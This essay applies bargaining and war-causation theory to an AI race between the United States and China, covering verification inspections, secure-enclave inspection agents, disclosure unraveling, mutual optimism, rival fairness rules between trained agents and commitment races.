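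In the original example, racing is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. Suppose B will cheat unless inspectors have at least a 60% chance of catching it, and inspections this thorough also reveal some of B's weak points to A. If what A learns would shift 12 from B to A in a race, A needs at least 62 to keep the deal. B still needs at least 30, because it can expel the inspectors and go back to expecting that much. Any deal that gives A between 62 and 70 therefore works. If what A learns would shift 24, A needs 74 and B still needs 30, which is more than the 100 available. Lighter inspections would reveal less, but B would then cheat.

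Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections exposed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the two states could make the inspections as thorough as they needed. This holds even if the new weapon would cause a large and sudden shift in power, provided the state has to choose to build it. The obstacle is that the inspecting state can't promise to ignore what else its inspectors learn.

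Iraq is a striking example of transparency making a deal harder to reach. After the Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, whom it had reasons to fear. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that hid the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security. In recordings of his meetings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

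Coe and Vaynman think the United States and Iraq would have avoided the war if inspections had not threatened Saddam. This may be too confident. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and an American government that wanted Saddam gone might not have settled for inspections, however thorough.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow a battleship through years of construction, so the limits on warships didn't need inspectors. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed them, because a state could quickly call up conscripts or switch civilian aircraft factories to military work. France wanted inspections so that it could watch Germany. Britain resisted, partly because inspectors would have seen how weak its forces were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness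 of the cupboard". Inspections would have revealed this weakness to Britain's enemies and also to France, which might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

The same pattern appears in the Cold War. Negotiations to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded after satellites made it possible to check those numbers from above. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in the three settings they study account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. The problem therefore arose in some very expensive rivalries, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the spending it caused.

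### Inspecting a data centre

Inspecting a data centre can reveal where its power and cooling systems are, and therefore how to shut it down, which matters if rivals are planning to deter each other by sabotage. Leaks of model weights and algorithms are more serious. An inspector who copies the weights has the model itself, and an important algorithmic improvement may be short enough to memorise.

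A leak of model weights would change the balance of power as well as reveal it. It could also make the race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models races for risky technologies. In its model, a state that is well behind does not use the technology unless it catches up. Stolen weights could let it catch up and use the technology.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspecting projects to build superintelligence. They draw on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control is easiest when inspectors can readily tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition. But they think a superintelligence project would look different from most civilian AI, and that a state could protect its other secrets by keeping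 the project's computers away from those that run military AI.

Separate buildings would protect the military's secrets, but not the weights and algorithms in the building the inspectors visit. Katzke and Futerman themselves warn that foreign spies could steal the weights of a closely guarded project. Any plan for mutual audits, including the one in *AI 2040*, depends on keeping such leaks small. Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspectors could tell the project apart from other AI work is doubtful if superintelligence is developed from the general-purpose models that companies already sell.

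### Showing only that the rules are being kept

The United States and the Soviet Union found a partial solution in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The missiles it banned were small and mobile, so satellites could not count them reliably. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that they could not let Soviet inspectors into their own most sensitive factories. They settled for regular access to a single production site, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. They accepted that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, because they wanted to protect their own secrets.

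A similar device at a data centre might report only the number of chips and the total amount of computation. It would not detect better algorithms, so a state could keep to a limit on computing power while its models went on improving. To detect this, inspectors would have to look at the models or the training code, which the device was supposed to keep private.

Software could inspect the information instead. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes an AI agent that can commit to forgetting what it has seen. The agent runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read. Schlegel and Sun apply this to a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in the market for information. A buyer wants to see a secret before paying for it, but has no reason to pay after seeing it. If the buyer's agent will forget the secret unless the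 sale goes through, the seller can safely show it to the agent.

A's inspecting agent could work in the same way. It would examine B's training records inside an enclave, report whether B had broken the rules, and delete everything else. The parties would get some of the benefits of conditional disclosure without handing all their decisions over to programs. The inspection need not be slow, since confidential computing on Nvidia's Hopper chips reduces performance by no more than about 7%.

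But the enclave has to be secure, and researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves by observing their timing and memory use. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which make chips with enclaves, are all American companies, so China might suspect a backdoor. The agent's forgetting also destroys evidence. If the agent reports a violation, A can't show anyone what the agent saw, and B can say that the agent was wrong.

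Another option is a third party that sees everything but reports only whether each side is complying. In principle, this lets each side verify the other's compliance without seeing its secrets. But both sides have to trust the third party to be competent and to keep what it learns confidential, and the CIA's infiltration of inspection teams in Iraq gives them reason to doubt that it would stay confidential. An agency holding both countries' secrets would also be a prime target for spies.

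### Threats that the other side can read

A program that makes a promise credible can also make a threat credible. Suppose A could sabotage B during a race, which would reduce A's payoff by a further 5 and B's by 25. A would gain nothing by doing this, so B can ignore the threat. Now suppose B can read the program that controls A's decisions and sees that A is bound to carry out the sabotage unless B accepts 10 of the 100. B expects 30 from an ordinary race, so refusing would leave it with 30 − 25 = 5. B therefore accepts the 10, which is 20 less than it could have expected from an ordinary race.

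The two still reach a deal. But B can anticipate this, and may do better by refusing to read A's program. If A knows that B won't read it, A gains nothing by binding itself to the threat. Refusing also means that B can't verify A's promises.

An intermediary could read A's program on B's behalf and certify only that it contains A's promises. A can make this less effective by writing a threat as a promise. For example, "I will not sabotage you if you accept 10" is a conditional promise, but whether it is also a threat depends on what A would have done otherwise, which the program may not show.

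Forgetting may help counter threats that rest on reputation. A negotiator may reject good offers so that others will think it never backs down. Schlegel and Sun point out that an agent that has credibly forgotten earlier offers can't keep up this kind of pressure. But repeated agreements also rely on memory, because B can't punish A for cheating last year if B has forgotten it.

### When silence gives a party away

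Sometimes the ability to prove something is harmful even if the party that has it wants to help. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give an example with a defender, an attacker and an AI adviser. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker does not know which. The attacker then chooses a major attack, a minor attack or none, with these payoffs:

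| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | defender 0, attacker −2 | defender −10, attacker 3 |
| Minor attack | defender 2, attacker 1 | defender 2, attacker 2 |
| No attack | defender 3, attacker 2 | defender 3, attacker 0 |

Without the adviser, a major attack gives the attacker 0.5 on average, a minor attack gives 1.5, and no attack gives 1. The attacker therefore makes a minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whether the defender is strong or weak.

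The adviser knows how strong the defender is, can prove it publicly, and wants the defender to do as well as possible. If the defender is strong, the adviser says so, the attacker doesn't attack, and the defender gets 3. But this means that when the adviser says nothing, the attacker concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, while the attacker's rises from 1.5 to 2.5, so their combined payoff falls by 4.5.

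This is the same unraveling that was supposed to bring hidden test scores into the open. It happens as economists predict, but it leaves the defender worse off than if everyone had remained ignorant. Governments could face a similar problem if they could prove that their data centres were secure against attack. Those with good security would prove it, and everyone would infer that the rest were easier to attack.

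Keeping the adviser's information private does not always help either. In another example from Mattsson and colleagues, the defender can guess which of two equally likely situations it is in, or decline to guess. It loses 10 if it guesses wrong. An uninformed defender declines, the attacker chooses its action accordingly, and the defender gets 3. If an adviser privately tells the defender which situation it is in, the defender does better by guessing, whatever the attacker does. But the attacker knows about the adviser, so it switches to its other action, and the defender gets 2, which is less than it would have got if the attacker had been sure the defender knew nothing.

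The adviser could prevent the harm in both examples by binding itself to silence beforehand. A defender that does not yet know whether it is strong or weak should welcome this, because 2 is better than −3.5. Once it knows it is strong, it would rather prove its strength and get 3. Governments would therefore have to agree, before running the tests, to keep their security results private, and they would need some way to stop a government with good results from leaking them. They would also lose the chance to prevent some attacks by proving their strength.

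Partial disclosure can do better than silence or full openness. Mattsson and colleagues describe a contest with four equally likely situations. In two, the defender is certain to win if it knows which situation it is in, and in the other two, the attacker is certain to win if it knows. Telling both sides everything or nothing gives the defender an even chance overall. If an adviser identifies only the situations that favour the defender, the defender's chance rises to three in four.

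Working out what to disclose can be extremely hard. Computer scientists have shown that finding the best policy for public disclosure is intractable in general, even for a restricted class of security games in which the attacker loses whatever the defender gains. Two governments negotiating over what to publish would each want the policy that favoured itself.

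## When the parties cannot tell who holds more leverage

Two governments that published everything might still not know which of them was stronger. Whether this prevents a deal depends on whether they agree on each side's chances. If A and B both think A has an even chance of winning the race, they agree on what racing is worth to each of them. But if each thinks it will probably win, there may be no deal both prefer to racing.

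### When both sides give the same odds

In Fearon's model, uncertainty that both sides share does not prevent a deal. If the prize is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning it, and racing costs each side 10, then each expects 40 from racing. Both therefore do at least as well under any split that gives each side between 40 and 60. An even split gives each side 50, which is what it would expect to win by racing, without the cost of the race.

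Dislike of risk widens the range of deals that both governments would accept. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Forethought assumes that both governments value resources by their logarithm, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. The base-10 logarithm of 10,000 is 4 and that of 1 is 0, so racing is worth 2 on average, the same as 100 units for certain. Each government should therefore prefer any guaranteed share above 1% of the total to racing. Both would accept an even split if the American chance of winning were between about 8% and 92%.

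Racing costs nothing in this example, so the whole range comes from the governments' dislike of risk. If they valued resources by their square root instead, which is a milder dislike of risk, the range would be much narrower:

| How governments value resources | Smallest share each accepts at even odds | American odds at which an even split suits both |
|---|---|---|
| By their logarithm | 1% | 8% to 92% |
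| By their square root | 26% | 30% to 70% |
| In proportion to the amount | 50% | about 50% only |

Nobody knows which row best describes the two governments. The logarithm may describe a government that mainly wants to survive and prosper, but probably not one that wants supremacy for its own sake.

### Settling before the odds become clear

Forethought argues that the two powers should settle early, because the gain from a deal tends to shrink as the odds become clearer. It measures the gain as what remains of the 10,000 units after each side receives just enough to stop it from racing. That is 9,800 at even odds, about 6,000 if one side has a 90% chance of winning, and about 900 if it has a 99% chance. Both sides can expect the odds to change, but neither can expect them to change in its favor, because its current estimate would already account for that.

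How much the parties would lose by waiting depends on how they would divide the gain later. Suppose the odds are even today but will be 90% in one side's favor in a year. If the two then share the gain equally, the leader will get about 7,000 units and the other side about 3,000. Before they know who will lead, each side values this prospect at about 4,600, a little less than the 5,000 it could have today. But if the leader can take the whole gain, the other side will get only 2.5, and each side values the prospect at only about 160.

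A side that is already ahead has more reason to wait. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and it and China would share the gain equally whenever they settled. A deal today gives the United States about 5,800. If its chance is equally likely to move to 70% or 90%, waiting gives it about 6,150 on average. Forethought's solution is for China to offer slightly more than that today. An offer of 6,200 would be enough, and China would prefer it to the risk of facing a stronger rival next year.

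Companies could make a similar deal. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, under which AI developers promise to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added this promise to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, in which developers cut corners on safety to win. The promise gives developers less reason to cut corners because they would have to give away much of what they win.

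Suppose two firms have capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, and each values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own. Before they know their capabilities, each expects a payoff of about 0.58 from the race. If they value donated money at 70% of money they keep, both should sign a promise to donate everything. The promise is worth 0.7 to each, because neither is then better off winning than losing and the winner takes every precaution.

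Once the firms know their capabilities, the leader will want to renegotiate. A leader ahead by 0.25 would get 0.5 with no clause and 0.7 with the original one, but 0.82 if it had to donate only 59%. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to abandon the clause. But in this example, which uses their formulas and the values they treat as typical, a leader ahead by more than 0.35 does better with no clause than with the original one. Two randomly chosen firms are at least that far apart about two-thirds of the time. Large leads are less common in more dangerous races, where the clause is also more valuable.

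Governments would face the same temptation. In Forethought's example, an American government whose chance of winning rose from 50% to 95% would value racing at about 6,300 units and would regret accepting 5,000. China would feel the same if the odds moved in its favor. Agreeing early makes a deal easier to reach but doesn't solve the commitment problem.

A shorter-term agreement would give each side less to regret. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But a review lets whichever side has become stronger demand better terms. If both sides know the date of the review, they may race to be stronger by then.

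### When each side expects to win

Conflicting estimates of the odds can eliminate the bargaining range. With a prize of 100 and costs of 10 each, if A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.6, A needs at least 60 and B at least 50. No division of the prize can satisfy both, because together they need 110.

To derive the general condition, let p_A be A's estimate of its own chance, p_B be B's estimate of its own chance, and c_A and c_B be the costs as fractions of the prize. A needs at least p_A − c_A and B needs at least p_B − c_B. Both can have what they need only if these add up to no more than 1, which means

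p_A + p_B − 1 ≤ c_A + c_B.

The left side is the amount by which the two estimates add up to more than 1. If A and B agree on the odds, their estimates add up to exactly 1, so the left side is zero and a deal always exists. In the example, the left side is 0.3, which is more than the costs of 0.2, so no deal exists.

Bargaining can fail even when only one side expects to win. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.45, the overlap of 0.25 still prevents a deal. If both sides are pessimistic, the range of acceptable deals is wider than it would be if they agreed on the odds. If one side is certain of victory, there is a deal only if the other puts its own chance at 0.2 or less. Goldstein thinks people may make this mistake about AI systems, because those who assume that AI will always be docile will see no need to bargain with it.

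Parties that disagree about their odds of winning can still reach a deal if they agree about the danger. If A and B both believed the race had an 8% chance of destroying the prize for everyone, A would need about 54 and B about 45, so a deal would be possible again. Joint tests of the risks could therefore help here too.

### Should rational parties ever disagree?

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the estimates, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have seen different evidence, because each treats the other's estimate as evidence, and they cannot both do this correctly and still disagree.

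*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) uses similar reasoning to argue against the popular idea that wars happen because both sides are optimistic. Suppose Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. If both agree, they each pay a small fee and bet on who has the higher number. Alice should not bet with a 4, even though it beats three of the six possible numbers and loses to only two. Bob will refuse to bet with a 3 or less, so if he agrees, her 4 can at best tie. Bob can reason the same way, so neither should bet with a 4. The same reasoning then rules out a 5. With a 6, each can expect only a tie and a fee, so they never bet.

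Their theorem applies this to war. It assumes that the two states start with the same probabilities, that war requires both to stand firm, and that either can choose a settlement instead. Averaged over all the situations in which they would fight, their chances of winning add up to 1, as do their shares from a settlement. Fighting also has a cost, so it can't be better for both states than settling, and at least one of them should settle. The theorem still holds under some kinds of irrationality, such as a habit of ignoring bad news.

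Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that this gives each state the power to impose peace on the other. Suppose B holds 80 of the 100 units in dispute today, and A could expect 50 from a fight. If B can always prevent the fight by proposing more talks, it never has to concede anything, and A is left with 20. War is then avoided because B can block it, regardless of what either side believes.

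In Slantchev and Tarar's own model, one side makes a demand and the other can respond by fighting, as in the earlier example where A demanded 70 because it thought B was probably weak. A and B race only if A is optimistic enough to make that demand and B is strong enough to refuse it. Slantchev and Tarar count this as mutual optimism. Fey and Ramsay reply that A stops being optimistic as soon as B refuses, and would then withdraw the demand if it could. Slantchev and Tarar answer that A may stay optimistic if B's strength can take three or more values, because a refusal may rule out only the lowest value and leave A optimistic enough to demand too much again.

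In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) still maintain that mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war when either side can start a fight alone. In another paper, they find that war can begin even when both sides are pessimistic. The dispute is partly about what should count as optimism. An AI race seems closer to Slantchev and Tarar's model, since either government can start racing without the other's consent. Fey and Ramsay's theorem therefore gives little assurance that two optimistic governments would settle.

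The dice game still shows that B's willingness to race should make A less confident. But A will stay just as confident if it attributes B's confidence to propaganda or stupidity. Each side may then try to prove the other wrong with a show of strength, which could start a war.

### Why shared data may not be enough

Aumann's result depends on the two people starting with the same probabilities, and Fey and Ramsay accept that war may be possible in their model if the two sides start with different ones. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies further assumptions in Aumann's proof. For example, it must be common knowledge between the two people that they started with the same probabilities and that each revises them in the standard way. American and Chinese officials could hardly know this about each other.

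Suppose A has better software and B has more factories, and both have complete inventories of each other's assets. A thinks there is a 0.7 chance that software will decide the race, while B thinks the chance is 0.4. A therefore gives itself a 0.7 chance of winning and B gives itself 0.6, as in the example with no deal. Exchanging more inventories won't help, because they already agree about who has what but disagree about which assets matter.

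Evidence about whether software will decide the race would bring their estimates closer, but perhaps slowly. Suppose they observe something that is twice as likely if software decides the race as if it doesn't. A's estimate that software will decide it rises from 0.70 to 0.82, and B's rises from 0.40 to 0.57. The overlap between their hopes of winning is still about 0.25, so there is no deal. After a second, independent observation of the same kind, the estimates are 0.90 and 0.73, the overlap falls to 0.18, and a deal becomes possible. By then B can expect a share of only about 17 to 20, and it may have spent the time between the two observations racing.

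### Measuring leverage in AI

Test scores do not settle which party holds more leverage because, as Goldstein points out, there is no obvious way to turn a percentage of correct answers into a percentage chance of winning a conflict. AI systems also behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those of their tests. Rival armies can often consult the record of earlier wars, but nobody has fought a war over advanced AI, and such a war might take place largely online. People and AI systems might also analyse the same evidence differently, which would make agreement harder still.

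Even the performance of a single model can be hard to measure. METR, a research organisation, estimates models' time horizons. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. In June 2026 METR gave three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and cautioned that its figures were not robust. Two governments could accept all of METR's data and still choose different estimates. They would then have to decide how much a longer time horizon would help in a race.

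The gap between two countries raises the same problem, because a six-month lead could be decisive or almost irrelevant, depending on how much luck matters. In the earlier example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same lead gave the leader a 62% or a 73% chance of winning. Suppose both countries agree on the size of the lead, but the leader believes the higher figure and its rival believes the lower one. The leader then puts its own chance of winning at 73% and the rival puts its own at 38%, for a total of 111%. The 11-point excess is larger than their combined racing costs of 10 (5 each), so no deal would satisfy both.

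*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* predicts that developers will keep their best models to themselves for longer. If they do, counting a rival's chips will be a less reliable way to judge its strength, because a country with fewer chips might have a better unreleased model.

The two countries' other assets are even harder to compare. China controls roughly 70% of the world's supply of rare earths and put export controls on them in 2025, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay. Chips, minerals, electricity and factories have no fixed value relative to one another. Spare power stations are of little use to a country without chips, and chip designs are of little use to their designer if nobody can manufacture them.

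The essay draws on the political scientist William Norris, who argues that economic pressure works only if the target needs the trade more than the state applying the pressure does, cannot buy the product elsewhere at a similar price, and finds the demand small enough to accept. Import figures alone are not enough to judge whether these conditions hold. China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, but total imports kept growing as companies turned to suppliers in Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan. Cutting off chips or rare earths would similarly hurt until the other side found a substitute, and the two sides may disagree about how long that would take.

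This kind of disagreement can prevent a deal even when the bargaining range is wide. Suppose A and B both expect 40 from an ordinary race. A thinks that cutting off chips would reduce B's payoff by 30, so it expects B to accept anything above 10. B thinks it would lose only 10 and refuses anything below 30. If A demands 85, B will refuse, even though A would do better with 65 than by racing. A could understand its own position exactly and still demand too much, because its mistake is about B's position.

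### Who can bind a state or a company?

Leverage also depends on whether the negotiator controls what it offers or threatens to withhold. A government can threaten less if it can't stop its companies from selling chips through third countries, and it can offer less if it can't make its laboratories slow down. In Norris's account, companies conduct the trade between states, and states give them reasons to act. Of the Japanese multinationals operating in China between 2012 and 2022, 81% adopted some strategy to reduce their risk, but only about a fifth decoupled.

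China Focus argues that AI should be easier to control than trade. Tens of thousands of exporters had to comply with trade restrictions, but only about two dozen organisations across the two countries work at the frontier of AI, and most have close ties to the state. Those ties evidently don't guarantee obedience, since the essay also reports that the Pentagon banned Anthropic's Claude after the company insisted on guarantees about military use. And once a laboratory releases a model's weights for anyone to download, neither the laboratory nor its government can take them back.

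Companies, too, may struggle to bind themselves. Forethought notes that in most common-law countries, people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, so a court might not enforce some promises to share a future windfall. Bova and colleagues add that a company with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A rival with either doubt should discount the promise, and the two companies may disagree about how much.

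### Narrowing the disagreement

Joint evaluations could at least remove disputes about how capable each side's models are. American and Chinese engineers already work together on an international committee that drafts AI standards, and China Focus suggests they use it to agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities. The essay compares this to civil aviation, where technicians agreed on measurements before governments agreed on what to do about them. An agreed measure would stop each side from choosing the test that favors it, but results showing that the two sides were evenly matched could also lead them to cut corners on safety.

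The tests would be more useful if they addressed the question on which the sides disagree. Before the tests, A and B could each write down what results they would expect if software mattered most and what they would expect if factories did. Each would then find it harder to explain the actual results away. Neither would have to change its mind, but both would learn whether they disagreed about the evidence or about what it meant.

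If they still disagree, they can make the split depend on a later result. Suppose A thinks there is a 0.7 chance that its best model will outperform B's on an agreed set of tests in two years, and B thinks there is a 0.4 chance. They could give A 80 if it does and 20 if it doesn't, with B getting the rest of the 100. A expects 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62, and B expects 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 56. Racing is still worth 60 to A and 50 to B by their own estimates, so both prefer this deal, even though no fixed split would satisfy them both. As in a bet, they can agree because each thinks the result will probably be in its favour.

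But a deal like this gives both sides a reason to race for a favorable test result. With 60 at stake, raising the chance of winning by 20 percentage points is worth 12, so A would spend another 10 to do it, and B might do the same. A smaller stake weakens this incentive. If A gets 71 after a good result and 36 after a bad one, A expects 60.5 and B expects 50, which is just enough for both to accept. With only 35 at stake, the same extra spending would gain 7, so neither would spend it. They can't reduce the stake much further, because with these estimates at least a third of the prize must depend on the result.

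Somebody also has to judge the result. Forethought suggests that the parties could appoint an AI system as arbiter, agree on its instructions in advance, and let it cancel the deal if the outcome is unclear. They would have to negotiate which system to use and how to phrase the question, and each would presumably distrust a system the other had built. Even if both trusted the arbiter, the loser would still get less than it had hoped for and might be able to resume racing.

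## Incompatible demands between fully informed parties

Suppose A and B no longer disagree about the odds. They both know that racing is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, and each knows what the other wants. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than racing, but the numbers don't determine which split they will agree on. If A will take no less than 65 and B no less than 40, their demands add up to 105, more than the 100 available, and they race even though neither has misjudged the other's strength.

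A wider range makes it easier to find some deal that suits both, but it also leaves more to argue about.

### Two reasonable rules and no deal

Economists have proposed several rules for choosing one deal from the range. Suppose A values a share x of the prize at x, and B values the rest at √(1 − x). B cares most about getting at least some of the prize, so a quarter of it is worth half as much to B as the whole. Each gets 0 without a deal, and both know all of this.

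John Nash's 1950 solution picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Here the product is x√(1 − x), which is largest when x = 2(1 − x), so A gets 66.7% of the prize. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's 1975 solution instead picks the efficient deal that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Each side could gain at most 1, by taking the whole prize, so x = √(1 − x) and A gets 61.8%.

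If A insists on the Nash solution and B on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, A claims 66.7% of the prize and B claims 38.2%. These add up to 104.9%, so both get nothing. Either side would have lost less than 0.05 in utility by accepting the other's solution, but each loses more than 0.57 when neither does.

More information would not tell them which rule is right. Both rules pick efficient deals, treat the two sides alike and ignore the units in which each side measures its payoffs. They differ over which other facts should count:

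- Suppose a new law forbids any deal that gives A more than 66.7%. The Nash solution stays where it was, because it never used the forbidden deals. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution cuts A's share from 61.8% to 48.1%, because the most A could hope for has fallen. A can fairly complain that it has lost out over deals nobody was going to choose.
- Suppose that in another dispute the best balanced deal gives each side 0.75, and either could get 1 only by leaving the other with 0. A new option then gives A 1 and B 0.7. The Nash solution moves to the new option, so B loses 0.05 even though no existing deal has become worse. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution raises both sides to about 0.77, using a lottery. Here B has the better complaint about the rival rule.

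Other rules lead to different claims. Maximising the sum of the payoffs would give A 75% of the original prize, but this result depends on how the parties compare their payoffs. If they counted B's payoffs double, the same rule would give B everything.

### AI systems trained on different norms

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this kind of conflict normative disagreement. They consider developers who separately train AI systems, each developer using their own idea of a fair outcome, and then let the systems interact. In one of their games, two players both get something only if they choose the same action. One action gives them 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 each. The first outcome has the larger total, the second is more equal, and tossing a coin between them maximises the product of the players' average payoffs.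 If the game were symmetric, every impartial rule would recommend the coin toss.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents in simple games, then paired agents that had trained separately. Each agent knew the other's rewards. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, these pairs typically cooperated. In two asymmetric games, cooperation fell slightly when both agents had trained on the same fairness rule and sharply when they had trained on different ones. Some agents also mistook their partner's fairness rule for cheating and punished it.

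Agents did better when they could follow several rules and switch after noticing that their counterpart was using another one. Pairs then failed to coordinate only if they had no acceptable rule in common. But Stastny and colleagues conclude that an agent which is less likely to end up without a deal is also easier to exploit. If A would accept either solution and B only Kalai-Smorodinsky, they settle on 61.8% and A gives up the difference. The agents in the experiments were simple and chose from a short list of rules, so the results show how the problem arises but not how often it would arise between advanced systems.

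### Bargaining in the laboratory

People also disagree about which rule to use, and more information can increase the disagreement. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf tested this in *Game-Theoretic Models and the Role of Information in Bargaining* (1979). Pairs of subjects bargained over how to divide lottery tickets. Each subject's tickets gave a chance at that subject's own cash prize, and the two prizes could differ in size. A pair that failed to agree in time got nothing.

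This design controls what the subjects know about each other's payoffs. Each subject wins either their prize or nothing, so anyone who prefers more money wants as many tickets as possible. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both divide the tickets equally, whatever the size of the prizes. Subjects who knew only their own prize mostly divided the tickets equally. When both subjects knew both prizes and the prizes were unequal, agreements shifted towards giving more tickets to the person with the smaller prize.

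Suppose one person's prize is four times as large as the other's. Splitting the tickets equally then gives that person four times the expected winnings, while equalising expected winnings requires giving the other person 80% of the tickets. Someone who knows both prizes can argue for whichever kind of equality favours them.

In *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (1982), Roth and Keith Murnighan varied who knew both prizes and whether the subjects knew what the other had been told. When the person with the smaller prize knew both, agreements tended to cluster around two points, equal tickets and equal expected winnings. Disagreement was most common when that person knew both prizes but the other knew only one and did not know that the first knew more. Some pairs still failed to agree and ended with nothing even when everything was common knowledge.

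The subjects were students bargaining for modest prizes, and governments have more time and better advisers. But the experiments still test the point directly, because the extra information changed what the subjects claimed without changing their power. Two governments that learned how much each stood to gain from AI might likewise find a new reason to disagree about who deserved more.

### Binding oneself first

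A party that expects such an argument may try to end it by making its own demand irrevocable, a tactic Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If A binds itself to demand 70, B gets 30 whether it accepts or races, so it may as well accept. If B binds itself first, it can demand 50 and leave A with 50. Each side therefore gets 20 more by binding itself first than it would if the other side did.

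Full information makes it more attractive for A to bind itself to a high demand. When A did not know whether B was strong or weak, a high demand could lead to a race. Now A knows exactly how much B will concede, so the demand is safe as long as B has not bound itself too.

Schelling imagined two parties bargaining by letter. A party is bound as soon as it signs a letter, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. If the letters cross, both parties are bound to demands that cannot both be met. Either party could have avoided this by waiting, but that would have let the other commit first. This creates a commitment race, in which each side hurries to bind itself before it knows what the other has done.

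AI systems could have the same problem even if they communicate much faster. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before either sees what the other has done. An AI could instead promise to drop its demand if it discovered a clash. But the other AI could exploit that promise by demanding more, so the first may prefer to commit unconditionally.

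Clifton suggests adding further layers of commitment. If the parties' ordinary commitments clash, they would try a second procedure, and if that failed, a third. This could help if both sides had built in compatible procedures, but they might disagree about the procedures too.

### When both sides try to commit

In Nash's demand game of 1953, both sides name their demands at the same time and fight if the demands are incompatible. Every split in the bargaining range is an equilibrium, because a side that asked for more would cause a fight. The model therefore explains why a deal can hold, but not how the two sides would choose it.

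*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) surveys later models in which an attempt to commit can fail. For example, a leader might announce a demand and later find that backing down is not too embarrassing. Vincent Crawford introduced this idea in 1982. In one version from the survey, an existing division stays in place unless somebody successfully challenges it.

Suppose the existing division gives A 60 and B 40, and each attempt to commit succeeds half the time. If only A succeeds, it gets 70 and B gets 30. If only B succeeds, each gets 50. If both succeed, they race. The table gives the average payoffs, with A's listed first, before the deduction for each attempt.

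| | B tries to commit | B does not try |
|---|---|---|
| A tries to commit | 57.5, 37.5 | 65, 35 |
| A does not try | 55, 45 | 60, 40 |

Either side gains 2.5 by trying if the other side also tries, and 5 if the other side does not. If each side gives up less than 2.5 to make an attempt, both will try, and they race one time in four. They do this even though they know each other's strength exactly and know that each would do better if neither tried.

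They could avoid the race by agreeing beforehand not to make such commitments. Baliga and Sjöström follow Schelling in ruling this out, because making commitments is part of the bargaining. This assumption may be too strong for governments that can inspect each other's negotiating systems. But they would need to start inspecting before either could commit, and to recognise commitments made outside those systems, such as a president's public promise.

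A more destructive race can make the problem worse. Suppose a side loses 4 each time it tries to commit. With the payoffs above, either side would try only if it expected the other not to. Now suppose each side loses 20 from racing instead of 10. A side that commits alone can take 10 more than before, because its opponent would lose more by racing. Trying then gains a side 5 even if the other side tries, so both try. Baliga and Sjöström derive a similar result for parties when neither knows how much the other would lose by committing. In their model, greater losses from war encourage challenges and so make war more likely.

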